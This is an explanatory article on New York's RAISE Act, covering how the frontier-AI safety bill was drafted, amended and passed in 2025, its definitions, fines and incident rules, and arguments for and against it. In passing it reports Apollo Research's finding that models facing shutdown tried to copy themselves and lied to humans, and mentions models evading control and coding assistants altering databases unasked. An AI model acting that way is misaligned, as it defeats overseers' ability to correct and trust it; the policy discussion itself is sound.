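# New York's RAISE Act: passage by the legislature in June 2025

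## How the bill was written, cut down and passed

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York bill that set safety rules for the companies building the largest artificial intelligence models. Both chambers of the state legislature approved it on 12 June 2025. The version they passed required these companies to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and hold back any model whose release would create an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The version its sponsors had introduced three months earlier would have required considerably more of them.

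A frontier model is one of the most capable and expensive AI systems of its day. Developers make one by running a very large number of calculations over a great deal of data. The bill's main threshold was 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million, which few companies can spend. In *The RAISE Act*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded before the vote, host Nathan Labenz estimated that the bill would cover around ten companies.

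The bill dealt with disasters in which somebody uses an AI model to help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or in which a model acting more or less on its own does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Such a disaster counted as a "critical harm" if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. No AI model had caused harm on that scale by June 2025, and the sponsors wanted rules in place before one did.

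### What New York took from California

California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in the summer of 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), attributes the veto to concern that the bill could stifle innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also objected to tying the rules to a model's size and cost, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous and the public might get a false sense of security.

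The RAISE Act took most of its provisions from SB 1047, including the computing threshold, the written safety protocol, the yearly outside audit, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the protection for employees. The drafters left out two of the parts that had caused the most trouble. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who worked on both bills, described the differences in TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. The New York bill would not make developers build a "kill switch" into their models. This mattered to developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since they cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The bill also would not hold a company accountable for critical harms just for post-training a frontier model, which means giving a finished model further training for its own purposes. This mattered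 to startups, many of which build on a model that a larger company trained.

The RAISE Act kept the size thresholds that Newsom had criticized, and its sponsors came to present them as an advantage because they exempted small companies.

By then Wiener had a new bill of his own, SB 53. MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, written in March 2025, describes how he had just put two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047 into it, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. He had left out the safety reporting for the time being, and observers expected him to wait for recommendations from an expert group that Newsom had set up. So for some months New York's bill was the fuller successor to SB 1047.

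### The sponsors and the March original

Alex Bores, a Democrat who represents much of the East Side of Manhattan, introduced the bill in the Assembly on 5 March 2025. Andrew Gounardes, a Democrat from Brooklyn, introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. Bores, who won his seat in 2022, told Labenz that he had worked in technology for nearly a decade, including almost five years at the data-analysis company Palantir, and had a master's degree in computer science with a specialization in machine learning. He said AI probably would not come near the top of his constituents' concerns, though many were uneasy about it once the subject came up.

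Bores had borrowed from California before. For an earlier bill, which stopped employers from claiming inventions that workers made in their own time, he copied the California statute exactly so that companies would not face two sets of rules. The industry eventually supported that bill. SB 1047 was harder to borrow from because it had not become law, so New York had no California statute to match.

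The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it, rested on four duties.

The first was the safety plan, which the bill calls a safety and security protocol. A large developer had to write one before deploying a frontier model, publish a copy with sensitive parts blacked out, and show the attorney general the full text on request.

The second was an annual audit. The developer had to hire an independent third party to check whether it was complying with the law. The auditor would see unredacted material, list any failures, and assess whether the staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and a redacted version would go to the public and the attorney general.

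Third, the bill required developers to disclose an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred.

The fourth duty protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the developer was breaking no law. The developer could not stop them from reporting their concern to the company or the attorney general, or punish them for doing so. "Employees" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers working on these risks. Each violation could cost the developer up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the person it had retaliated against.

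### What the amendments removed

New York reprints a bill each time its sponsor amends it, adding the letter A to the first amended print and B to the second. Open States' *A 6453* (2025), a public tracker's history of the Assembly bill, dates the Assembly's A print to 16 May, when the bill was before the Committee on Science and Technology. That committee sent it to the Codes Committee on 29 May. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) dates the Senate's A print to 3 June. The B print, which both chambers issued on 9 June, was the text they voted on.

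The New York State Senate's B print of the act (2025) omits four provisions of the March original: the annual audit, the whole section on employees, a duty to publish a plan before training, and a rule on corporate structure.

The duty before training applied to any company that was not yet a large developer but was setting out to train a model that would make it one. It had to adopt and publish a shorter safety plan before it began, which could omit the testing procedures because there was no model to test yet. With this clause removed, a new entrant could train a frontier model without publishing anything, and it needed a plan only when it was about to deploy the model. A small edit to the definition of critical harm is consistent with this shift away from regulating training. The original definition covered harm from a developer's "creation, use, storage, or release" of a model, and the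 passed bill dropped "creation".

The corporate-structure rule was aimed at companies that might place a model in a subsidiary with no assets. It required courts to disregard the formal separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. A related clause voided contracts that shifted liability onto a developer's customers. The amendments removed both provisions, though judges can still disregard a sham company's separate legal status under general law.

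The audit and the employee section were the larger loss, because both could show whether a company was following its safety plan. The original bill required a yearly audit and protected employees who spoke up between audits. The passed bill left the attorney general with the plan and the company's test records and incident reports, along with a ban on knowingly false or misleading statements. New York's labor law protects workers in general who report a lawbreaking employer or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but the deleted section was written for employees of AI companies, where the danger may be hard to show and the conduct legal.

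The timing of these cuts is less certain than their extent. The employee section was probably cut in the last amendment. A reader who commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause blog post in support of the bill, wrote that the protections were still in the A print of 3 June but completely gone from the B print of 9 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York* (2025) fits that account. Its summary carries the number of the Assembly's A print and still lists audits, employee protections, percentage fines and the corporate-structure rule. But the summary is dated 5 March, when only the original bill existed, so it may describe the original under a later number. Audits and the corporate-structure rule were most likely cut on 9 June along with the employee section. There is no evidence either way for the duty before training.

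If that is right, the heaviest cuts came at the last possible moment. New York requires a bill to be in final form for three days before a vote, unless the governor waives the requirement. The B print came out on a Monday, and both chambers voted that Thursday, which one senator described on the floor as the last day of the session.

Bores had publicly argued for the lost provisions. According to the description of his interview with Labenz, he stressed the importance of third-party audits and whistleblower protections, among other things. In a radio interview on 24 June, Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), he discussed how amendments had curtailed the bill.

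Both provisions gained support from California on 17 June, five days after the vote, when Newsom's expert group published its final report. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy named third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection among the main ways to make AI developers more transparent. Outside evaluation of a model's risks differs somewhat from the compliance audit in the March original, but both reflect a similar view that a developer should not be the only judge of its own safety. Gounardes and Bores responded with a joint statement on the New York State Senate's website, noting that their bill had passed both houses and was awaiting the governor's decision. The bill now included the safety reporting that Wiener had left out of his February draft of SB 53, but lacked that draft's whistleblower protections.

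### How the fines changed

The amendments also changed the maximum penalties. The original bill let the attorney general seek up to 5 per cent of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15 per cent for any later one. The passed bill capped these penalties at $10 million and $30 million respectively.

This change reduced the penalties only for larger companies. The two schemes give the same penalties when the percentages are applied to $200 million, since 5 per cent of that is $10 million for a first violation and 15 per cent is $30 million for later ones. The passed bill was harsher below $200 million and more lenient above it.

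| Total compute cost | Original, first / later violation | Passed bill, first / later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million / $15 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $200 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $500 million | $25 million / $75 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million / $150 million | $10 million / $30 million |

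The top row shows the low end of the range, since the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million. The change doubled the maximum fine for a company that had just passed that threshold and cut it by four fifths for one that had spent $1 billion. The original percentages applied to everything a developer had spent on training its frontier models, so the maximum would have risen with each new model. The new maximum stays fixed as training budgets grow, so the largest developers, whose models gave rise to the bill, gained most from the change.

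The change may have had a practical reason. The percentages depended on a compute figure that developers were to file with the attorney general alongside the annual audit report. The passed bill requires neither the audit nor the filing, so there would have been no official figure from which to calculate a percentage fine.

### The vote

On 12 June, the Senate moved the bill from the Committee on Internet and Technology, where it had sat since March, to the Rules Committee, which, according to PolicyRisk's *S 6953* (2025), approved it by 20 votes to 0. It then went to the floor as Calendar Number 1889, in a long series of bills on property-tax exemptions and land transfers. The Senate passed it and sent it to the Assembly, which substituted it for Bores's identical bill and passed it the same day.

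The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22. By Mowshowitz's count, Assembly Democrats voted 95 to 0 in favor and Republicans split 24 to 22. In the Senate, all 21 Republicans who voted supported the bill, as did 37 of 38 Democrats. Two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, co-sponsored it. The votes came while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *AISN 57 The RAISE Act*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that 260 state legislators from both parties had written to Congress to oppose the moratorium, which Congress later dropped.

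Opponents complained afterwards that the legislature had rushed. Mowshowitz rejects this, saying that the bill had been public for months and had "debate on the floor". But the Senate, at least, did not debate it. The New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025) shows that the clerk read the title and called the roll, and then only Gounardes rose to explain his vote. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only vote against the bill and gave no reason.

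Gounardes told his colleagues that he was talking about the most expensive AI systems under development, not people using ChatGPT to answer a question. In his view, these systems had gone far beyond anyone's ability to understand fully. He said that no law required their makers to have a safety plan and that this would be the first in the country to do so. He cited an op-ed from the week before by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which he presented as a plea for government to require safety plans, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan", although the bill's drafters had deliberately left out a kill switch. He also said that the technology was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. This was a stronger claim than his bill needed, since its duties were based on unreasonable risk, whether or not any model had such a capability yet.

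Some accounts of the bill did not reflect the amendments. The Assembly's press release still described a third-party review, and *Monday Morning Memo*, a newsletter from O'Donnell Solutions, described protections for employees and whistleblowers. Gounardes's release on the New York State Senate's website was closer to the text, describing safety standards and incident reporting. The legislature delivered the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul on 9 December 2025, almost six months after passing it.

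## What the passed bill required of AI developers

The bill sent to Governor Hochul was five printed pages long, and definitions took up more than half of it. Its duties were short, and how much they required of developers depended on a few definitions, chiefly those of "frontier model", "large developer", "critical harm", "deploy" and "safety incident". The amendments changed all five definitions, mostly in the developers' favor.

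### Which companies the bill covered

Under the New York State Senate's B print, a model normally had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs to count as a frontier model. The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, to give the smaller model similar capabilities. A distilled model counted if the larger model had exceeded both thresholds and the distillation cost more than $5 million.

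Developers were to calculate compute cost by pricing the computing used in the final training run at average published US cloud rates from the start of training, regardless of what they had paid. The New York State Senate's original March version counted computing "used in training a model", which could have included abandoned runs and experiments. The passed bill's wording, "final training run", excluded those and made the threshold harder to reach.

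The two normal tests coincide when a quintillion (10^18) operations cost one dollar, because 10^26 operations then cost exactly $100 million. As computing gets cheaper than that, the cost test becomes the harder one to meet, and a model can use well over 10^26 operations without being a frontier model.

The duties applied only to large developers, meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on compute for frontier models.

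The bill would not apply to a company that had trained two models at $60 million each. The company would have spent $120 million in total, but neither model cost more than $100 million, so it would have no frontier model and none of its spending would count.

A startup that spends $6 million distilling another company's frontier model has a frontier model of its own, but it would have to make 17 such models to pass the $100 million threshold for a large developer.

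A company with a single $150 million training run above 10^26 operations meets every test at once. Any model that meets the normal tests has already cost more than $100 million, so the separate spending total mattered only to companies that relied on distillation. Bores told Labenz in their podcast interview that the distillation clause was largely a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had attracted wide attention with a cheaply trained model. He thought that model would not have been covered, because the OpenAI model he believed it had learned from was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

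In the original March bill, the $5 million cost threshold for distilled models appeared only in the definition of a large developer, so a company that already qualified would have had to treat even its cheapest distilled models as frontier models. The passed bill exempted distilled models below the threshold. It also exempted universities doing academic research and transferred the duties to anyone who bought a frontier model outright.

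Very few models met the definition when the legislature voted. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which the research group published two weeks before the vote, identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok-3 that February. A list of estimates that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 puts it at 4.6 × 10^26, so it would have failed the cost test only if a quintillion operations cost less than about 22 cents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was borderline. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 was speculative, and the likely range began well below the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fell short at 6.4 × 10^25.

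Developers seldom publish these figures, and the list had no number for some leading models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, Labenz's guess of about ten companies looks too high for June 2025. It was a better guess for later years, since Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Leading companies can now easily meet the spending test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That sum covers far more than final training runs, but it is almost a hundred times the bill's threshold. The amended law keeps the figure of 10^26 operations and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), identifies the largest developers as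 those with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

### Which harms counted

To count as a critical harm, a disaster had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Bores said, as an example, that a model would make no material difference if it gave the same rough overview of building a nuclear weapon that anyone could find on Google.

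The harm also had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a crime committed by an AI model. In the second case, the model had to act with "no meaningful human intervention", and the crime had to be one in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Labenz called this "automated crime", and Bores liked the phrase and said he would use it.

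The original bill required only that the model act with "limited human intervention". A cyberattack that cost banks $2 billion would fall outside both versions if a criminal directed the model at every step, and within both if the model started and finished the attack unprompted. The two versions could lead to different results if a criminal gave the model a one-line order and walked away. Bores said the original would cover a model that largely carries out a task after being told to do it. Under the passed bill, a court might decide that the order was itself meaningful human intervention.

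Weapons cases would usually involve a person who builds or uses the weapon. The original let the state attribute that person's act to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The passed bill replaced this with three conditions, all of which had to hold:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
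- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to grow a pathogen, the original bill would have required the attorney general to show that the advice helped substantially. The passed bill would also require the attorney general to show that such an attack was a probable result of what the developer did. That test is demanding because a company with many millions of users can foresee that somebody will try to make a weapon, even if it is not probable that anybody will succeed.

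The third condition helps a developer that took every reasonable precaution. It may not help companies that publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, because a court might regard keeping the weights private as a reasonable security measure.

### The safety plan and its records

The bill required a large developer to implement a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against critical harm and cybersecurity measures that would withstand "sophisticated actors", a term Bores said included nation states. It also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

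The most detailed requirements concerned testing. The developer had to explain how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests had to cover whether somebody could increase that risk by misusing the model, modifying it, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. They also had to cover whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user. The items on computing power and evading control were new since March, and are among the few places where the amendments made the bill stricter.

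Other amendments loosened the requirements for the protocol. The original bill required a developer to state its commitments precisely enough that the company or an outsider could readily check whether it had kept them. The passed bill required only that the protocol "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the law. The duty to "implement" the protocol supports Mowshowitz's reading that the bill obliges companies to follow their protocols, although a vague protocol would be hard to violate.

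The developer had to publish the protocol conspicuously and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees and customers, or to withhold information controlled by law. If state officials asked, it had to show them a fuller version, redacted only where federal law required.

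The developer also had to keep the unredacted protocol, with the dates of any revisions, and its test records for as long as the model was deployed and five years afterwards. The test records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The passed bill covered only tests used in assessments that the law or the company's own protocol required, whereas the original bill covered those used in any assessment of the model. A company might therefore not have had to record an alarming result from an experiment outside its protocol. The state could see only the protocol on request, so the attorney general would probably have needed an investigation or a lawsuit to obtain test results.

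The developer also had to put in place appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to review the protocol every year in light of its models' new capabilities and the industry's best practices, and publish the new version if it made material changes. The bill banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions about these documents.

### When a developer had to hold a model back

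Under the bill's strongest provision, a large developer had to hold back any frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would judge that risk themselves, without needing an agency's approval in advance, and the attorney general could challenge their judgment in court.

Bores described the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk as largely letting companies grade their own homework. He said a company should not release a model if its own tests showed a massive risk. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* likewise describes a ban on releasing a model that the developer determines to be too dangerous. The bill's text was stricter because it did not mention the developer's own conclusion, so the attorney general could argue that a risk was unreasonable even if the company had tested the model and thought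 it safe.

The bill did not define "unreasonable". When Labenz asked how a company could know it had tested a model thoroughly enough, Bores gave what he called the "short totally unsatisfying answer" that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do. That standard works well for driving, where courts have long experience of what careful people do, but courts have almost no such experience with frontier AI.

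Labenz illustrated the difficulty with a pandemic on the scale of COVID, which he took to have killed 10 million people. A model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing another would cause an expected 100 deaths (10,000,000 × 1/100,000), the bill's threshold for critical harm. The bill offered no way to tell whether a chance that small was unreasonable. It also left open whether a model's benefits could offset its risks, and whether a developer could point to equally dangerous models that its rivals had already released. Courts would probably have looked to what other large developers were doing.

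### Whether internal use counted

Companies often use a new model themselves before releasing it, and commentators disagreed about whether the bill covered that. Mowshowitz explains deploying as "meaning externally", and MultiState's reference to "releasing" a model implies the same. The bill's wording favors the view that internal use was covered. To deploy meant "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties, and the first half would be redundant if only outside release counted. The definition of critical harm also listed a developer's "use" of a model separately from its "release". Bores told Labenz that general internal use would trigger the duties in the original bill, which had the same wording on this point, and that he now saw more of the risk coming from inside companies.

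*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use of a model can be riskier than a public release. Companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal model change code or launch training runs, which they would never let a customer's chatbot do.

The bill made exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. The original version limited these exceptions to what was "reasonably necessary". The amendments deleted that limit, making it easier for a company to describe everyday use as development.

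Using an unreleased model to write the company's billing software clearly counted as deployment, while running safety tests on it was clearly exempt. The bill was less clear about using the model to design its successor. The exception for evaluation covered "other frontier models" and the exception for training and development did not, which suggests that work on a successor counted as deployment. The company could reply that the same research was also improving the existing model.

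The attorney general might never have learned of such a case. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use does not generate the usual outside signals, such as user complaints or press coverage. The amendments had also already removed the bill's protections for employees who might report it. The amended law defines deployment as access for third parties and deals with internal use separately.

### Reporting incidents within 72 hours

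A developer had to report any critical harm it knew of, which the original definition of a safety incident had not listed. It also had to report four kinds of event that might come before one:

- a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
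- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

None of these was reportable unless it also provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Labenz observed that coding assistants already do things nobody asked for, such as altering a database. Bores replied that this would not count unless it raised the risk of a disaster. Similarly, he said a company would have to report a security lapse if China stole its code, but not if a janitor glimpsed the code on an unlocked screen.

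The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), which addresses the A print, calls the definition ambiguous and warns that developers would have to account for "theoretical incidents". The passed text required an actual event, but it was ambiguous about how much evidence of increased risk was enough.

The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, or after learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Suppose a company's security staff notice on Monday that an unusually large amount of data has left a server holding a frontier model's weights. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday they find logs indicating that an outsider copied the weights, and on Thursday an investigator confirms the theft. The 72 hours most likely run from Tuesday's discovery, so the report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday. If the company could wait for confirmation,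 the reasonable-belief trigger would have no purpose, though the company might argue for that reading because the bill joined the two triggers with "or".

The company would still have to decide whether the theft raised the risk of critical harm. If its tests had shown that the model could give real help to somebody making a biological weapon, the theft would raise that risk, since a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the model had no such ability, the company might conclude that it did not have to report the theft.

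The report had to include only the date of the event, the reasons it qualified as a safety incident, and a "short and plain statement" describing it. Mowshowitz's sample report is two sentences long. The company had to send its report to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, but did not have to tell the public, explain how the theft happened, or follow up with what it learned later.

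### Enforcement and reach

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Courts would set fines according to the severity of the violation, up to the $10 million and $30 million caps. The bill did not define what counted as one violation, so a company that deployed a dangerous model without a protocol might have committed one or several. The attorney general could also seek an injunction. An order to withdraw a popular model could cost a company far more than the fine.

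The amendments added a statement that the bill created no private right of action, so people harmed by a model could not sue a developer for breaking this law. They could still sue under other laws, such as those on negligence. The developer could argue in its defense that someone else was responsible.

The passed bill also had a new clause limiting it to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company based elsewhere would have been covered if it offered its model to New Yorkers. Bores had told Labenz that any employees or business presence in the state would be enough, but a New York sales office would not have been enough under the new clause, which depended on where the model was. The clause also weakened the bill's coverage of internal use, because a company that built a model in California and let only its California staff use it would have had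 no duties until the model reached New York.

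## The case for the bill and the case against it

Supporters of the RAISE Act said it would require little of a responsible AI company, while opponents said it would drive companies out of New York. Both sides made their case in letters, op-eds and advertisements during 2025. Several of the opponents' objections concerned outside audits, which the legislature removed from the bill before the vote.

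### Turning promises into law

The bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, wrote in a May 2025 op-ed, *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, that it put into law what some companies had already promised. In promises to the Biden White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, several large companies had agreed to write safety plans and do red teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find out what harm it can do. Bores told the reporter Caitlin Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that the bill held companies to "even less than what they promised". He complained in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that companies were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety cards, which summarize a model's test results.

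In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argues that competition pushes AI companies to cut safety testing. He describes a company that spends six months on testing while a rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses market share, so it tests its next model for three months, then two, then one. Bores says labs are already shortening their tests, and that a legal minimum would stop them from gaining an advantage by doing so.

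The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms, replied that many developers already followed safety protocols, so the bill would duplicate them and add bureaucracy. Bores had the stronger argument, because a company can drop a voluntary plan whenever it becomes inconvenient. But the bill would only partly have stopped the race he described. It set no minimum testing time, so the careful company could still have cut its tests to one month and rewritten its protocol to match. The company would have had to publish the change, and the attorney general could have argued that the new plan no longer offered reasonable protection.

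The sponsors drew heavily on the industry's own findings as evidence of danger. OpenAI had reported that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. The International AI Safety Report, which an international expert panel advised on, stated that evaluators preferred one model's plans for biological weapons to plans by experts with doctorates 72 per cent of the time. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models, found that models told to pursue a goal at all costs would try to copy themselves to new servers and lie to humans if it appeared that they would be shut down. After the vote, Gounardes (2025), in *Sam Altman is Right*, cited a warning from OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant".

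Writing a plan for a weapon is much easier than building one, and the models Apollo tested were following an extreme instruction in a laboratory. Still, the companies' own findings were good evidence that the risk was worth testing for, and the bill mainly required testing.

The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode argued that legislators had waited too long to deal with social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

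Some supporters thought the bill did too little. Mowshowitz called it "insufficient on its own" and thought its drafters had gone to great lengths to spare companies any substantial cost. He noted that the fines would not grow with the damage, even if an incident cost billions of dollars. He backed it strongly anyway, because the public could criticize safety plans once companies had to publish them.

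### The poll

Supporters often cited a poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers favored the bill and 8 per cent opposed it. In *NEW POLL*, Shelter (2025) reports that his firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May. Support was 87 per cent among Democrats, 82 per cent among Republicans and 71 per cent among unaffiliated voters.

The result deserves some caution. Empire Report, a New York political news site, ran Shelter's article as sponsored content, and the article doesn't give the question's wording or name a client. Shelter describes the bill as making companies test for catastrophic risks such as "disruptions to our power grid", which few people would oppose. The breakdown by race is also hard to reconcile with the total of 84 per cent. Shelter puts support at 97 per cent among Black voters, 90 per cent among white voters and 79 per cent among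 Hispanic voters. Those groups alone could produce that total only if more than half the sample was Hispanic, so either voters of other backgrounds were much less supportive or one of the figures is wrong.

The interviews also took place before the last amendments weakened the bill. The poll is decent evidence that New Yorkers liked the idea of safety testing, but it doesn't measure their opinion of the final text.

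### The campaign against the bill

On 12 May, eight organizations and one individual sent legislative leaders a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signers, who included the industry groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, called the bill premature and said its supporters had not shown that the benefits would outweigh the costs. On 29 May, a group of venture investors, including Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures, sent a second letter, which appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025).

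Both letters criticized the annual audit. The investors argued that qualified AI auditors barely existed, so a mandate would cause long delays and give an unproven profession great power over products. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, also warned of a shortage of auditors. This was a fair practical objection, and the amendments resolved it by removing the audit requirement.

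The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), opposed the RAISE Act and other AI bills in a memo. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) quotes the network's claim that the proposals "go far beyond targeted oversight". The network also warned that educators and domestic violence services could face legal trouble for using AI. That warning did not apply to the RAISE Act, which placed no duties on people who merely used AI. Bores responded with a jibe about one of a16z's hires rather than answering the memo.

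The day after the vote, Bores said on X that a16z had been calling legislators to rally opposition, according to National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025). Transformer found in state records that the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. From the start of June, it also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements about RAISE appeared more than 6 million times.

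Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group that represents Google and Meta, said on 18 June that the bill was well-intentioned but would heavily burden businesses, "especially startups and smaller companies". The group urged Hochul to veto it.

### Would it burden small companies?

Brianna January of Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The joint letter her organization had signed in May put the number of AI startups in the state at more than 2,000. Mowshowitz answered that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. He was right about ordinary startups, because the bill imposed no duties on a company until it had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models.

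The American Innovators Network claimed on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that this total built up over a company's life and included all its research, so "every startup will eventually be covered". The total did build up, but it counted only the final training runs of frontier models, so a startup that never trained one would have stayed at zero.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a narrower worry on X the day after the vote. He wrote that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Anthropic had taken no official position. Gounardes told TechCrunch that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. Bores accused Clark of scaremongering and said courts typically reserved the largest fines for severe violations.

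Frazier made a better argument when he compared the covered companies with one another. A rich lab might treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, while the same fine could bankrupt a much smaller one. He also feared that an understaffed attorney general would pursue the smallest labs because they have the fewest lawyers. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) replied that any fine or compliance cost is harder on small companies, and that a company with a nine-figure computing budget can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it. The maximum fine for a first violation was less than a tenth of what the smallest covered company would have spent on computing, which supports Salib's argument.

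The sponsors went too far in promising "no burden on any academic or startup". Transformer notes that the bill would cover companies that train very large models before they have any revenue, and suggests that Ilya Sutskever's startup, Safe Superintelligence, is likely to be one of them.

### Would it stop the release of open models?

Some companies let customers use a model only through the company's own servers, where it can watch for misuse and block users, while others publish the model's weights for anyone to download and change. The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, wrote to legislative leaders on 10 June to defend open release. It said the bill would probably serve as a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York, because their developers could not foresee or prevent everything others might do with them. Startups that depended on free models would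 then have to pay for one or use something worse. This was sounder than the eviction notice argument, because a startup could lose its supplier even if the bill placed no duties on the startup itself.

The Alliance overstated the liability. The state could fine a developer for breaking one of the bill's duties, not for all harm done with its models, and the conditions on foreseeability and prevention limited when another person's act counted against the developer. The Alliance seems to have meant these conditions when it complained of "untested concepts", although they protected its members.

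Both sides compared AI to cars. The signers of the joint letter said the bill was like holding a manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. His comparison is closer to the bill, which mainly required precautions before release.

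The objection still has force for the most capable open models. The bill required a developer to test what could happen if somebody modified its model, and anyone who downloads the weights can modify it. The bill's bar on deployment might therefore have allowed a company to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights. Critics also argued that content filters were a better remedy than legislation, but filters offer little protection once users run the model on their own machines.

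Project DisCo, a technology policy blog, objected that the bill placed every duty on the original developer and none on those who modify a model or build it into a product. The drafters had deliberately exempted those companies because many are startups. The exemption addressed the complaint about small companies but made the one about open models harder to answer.

The AI Alliance also called the computing threshold a poor measure of risk, because smaller and more efficient models already competed with the largest ones. That is a good reason to think the bill covered too few models, but it does not support the claim that the bill would crush startups, since the threshold excluded their cheaper models.

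### What is an unreasonable risk?

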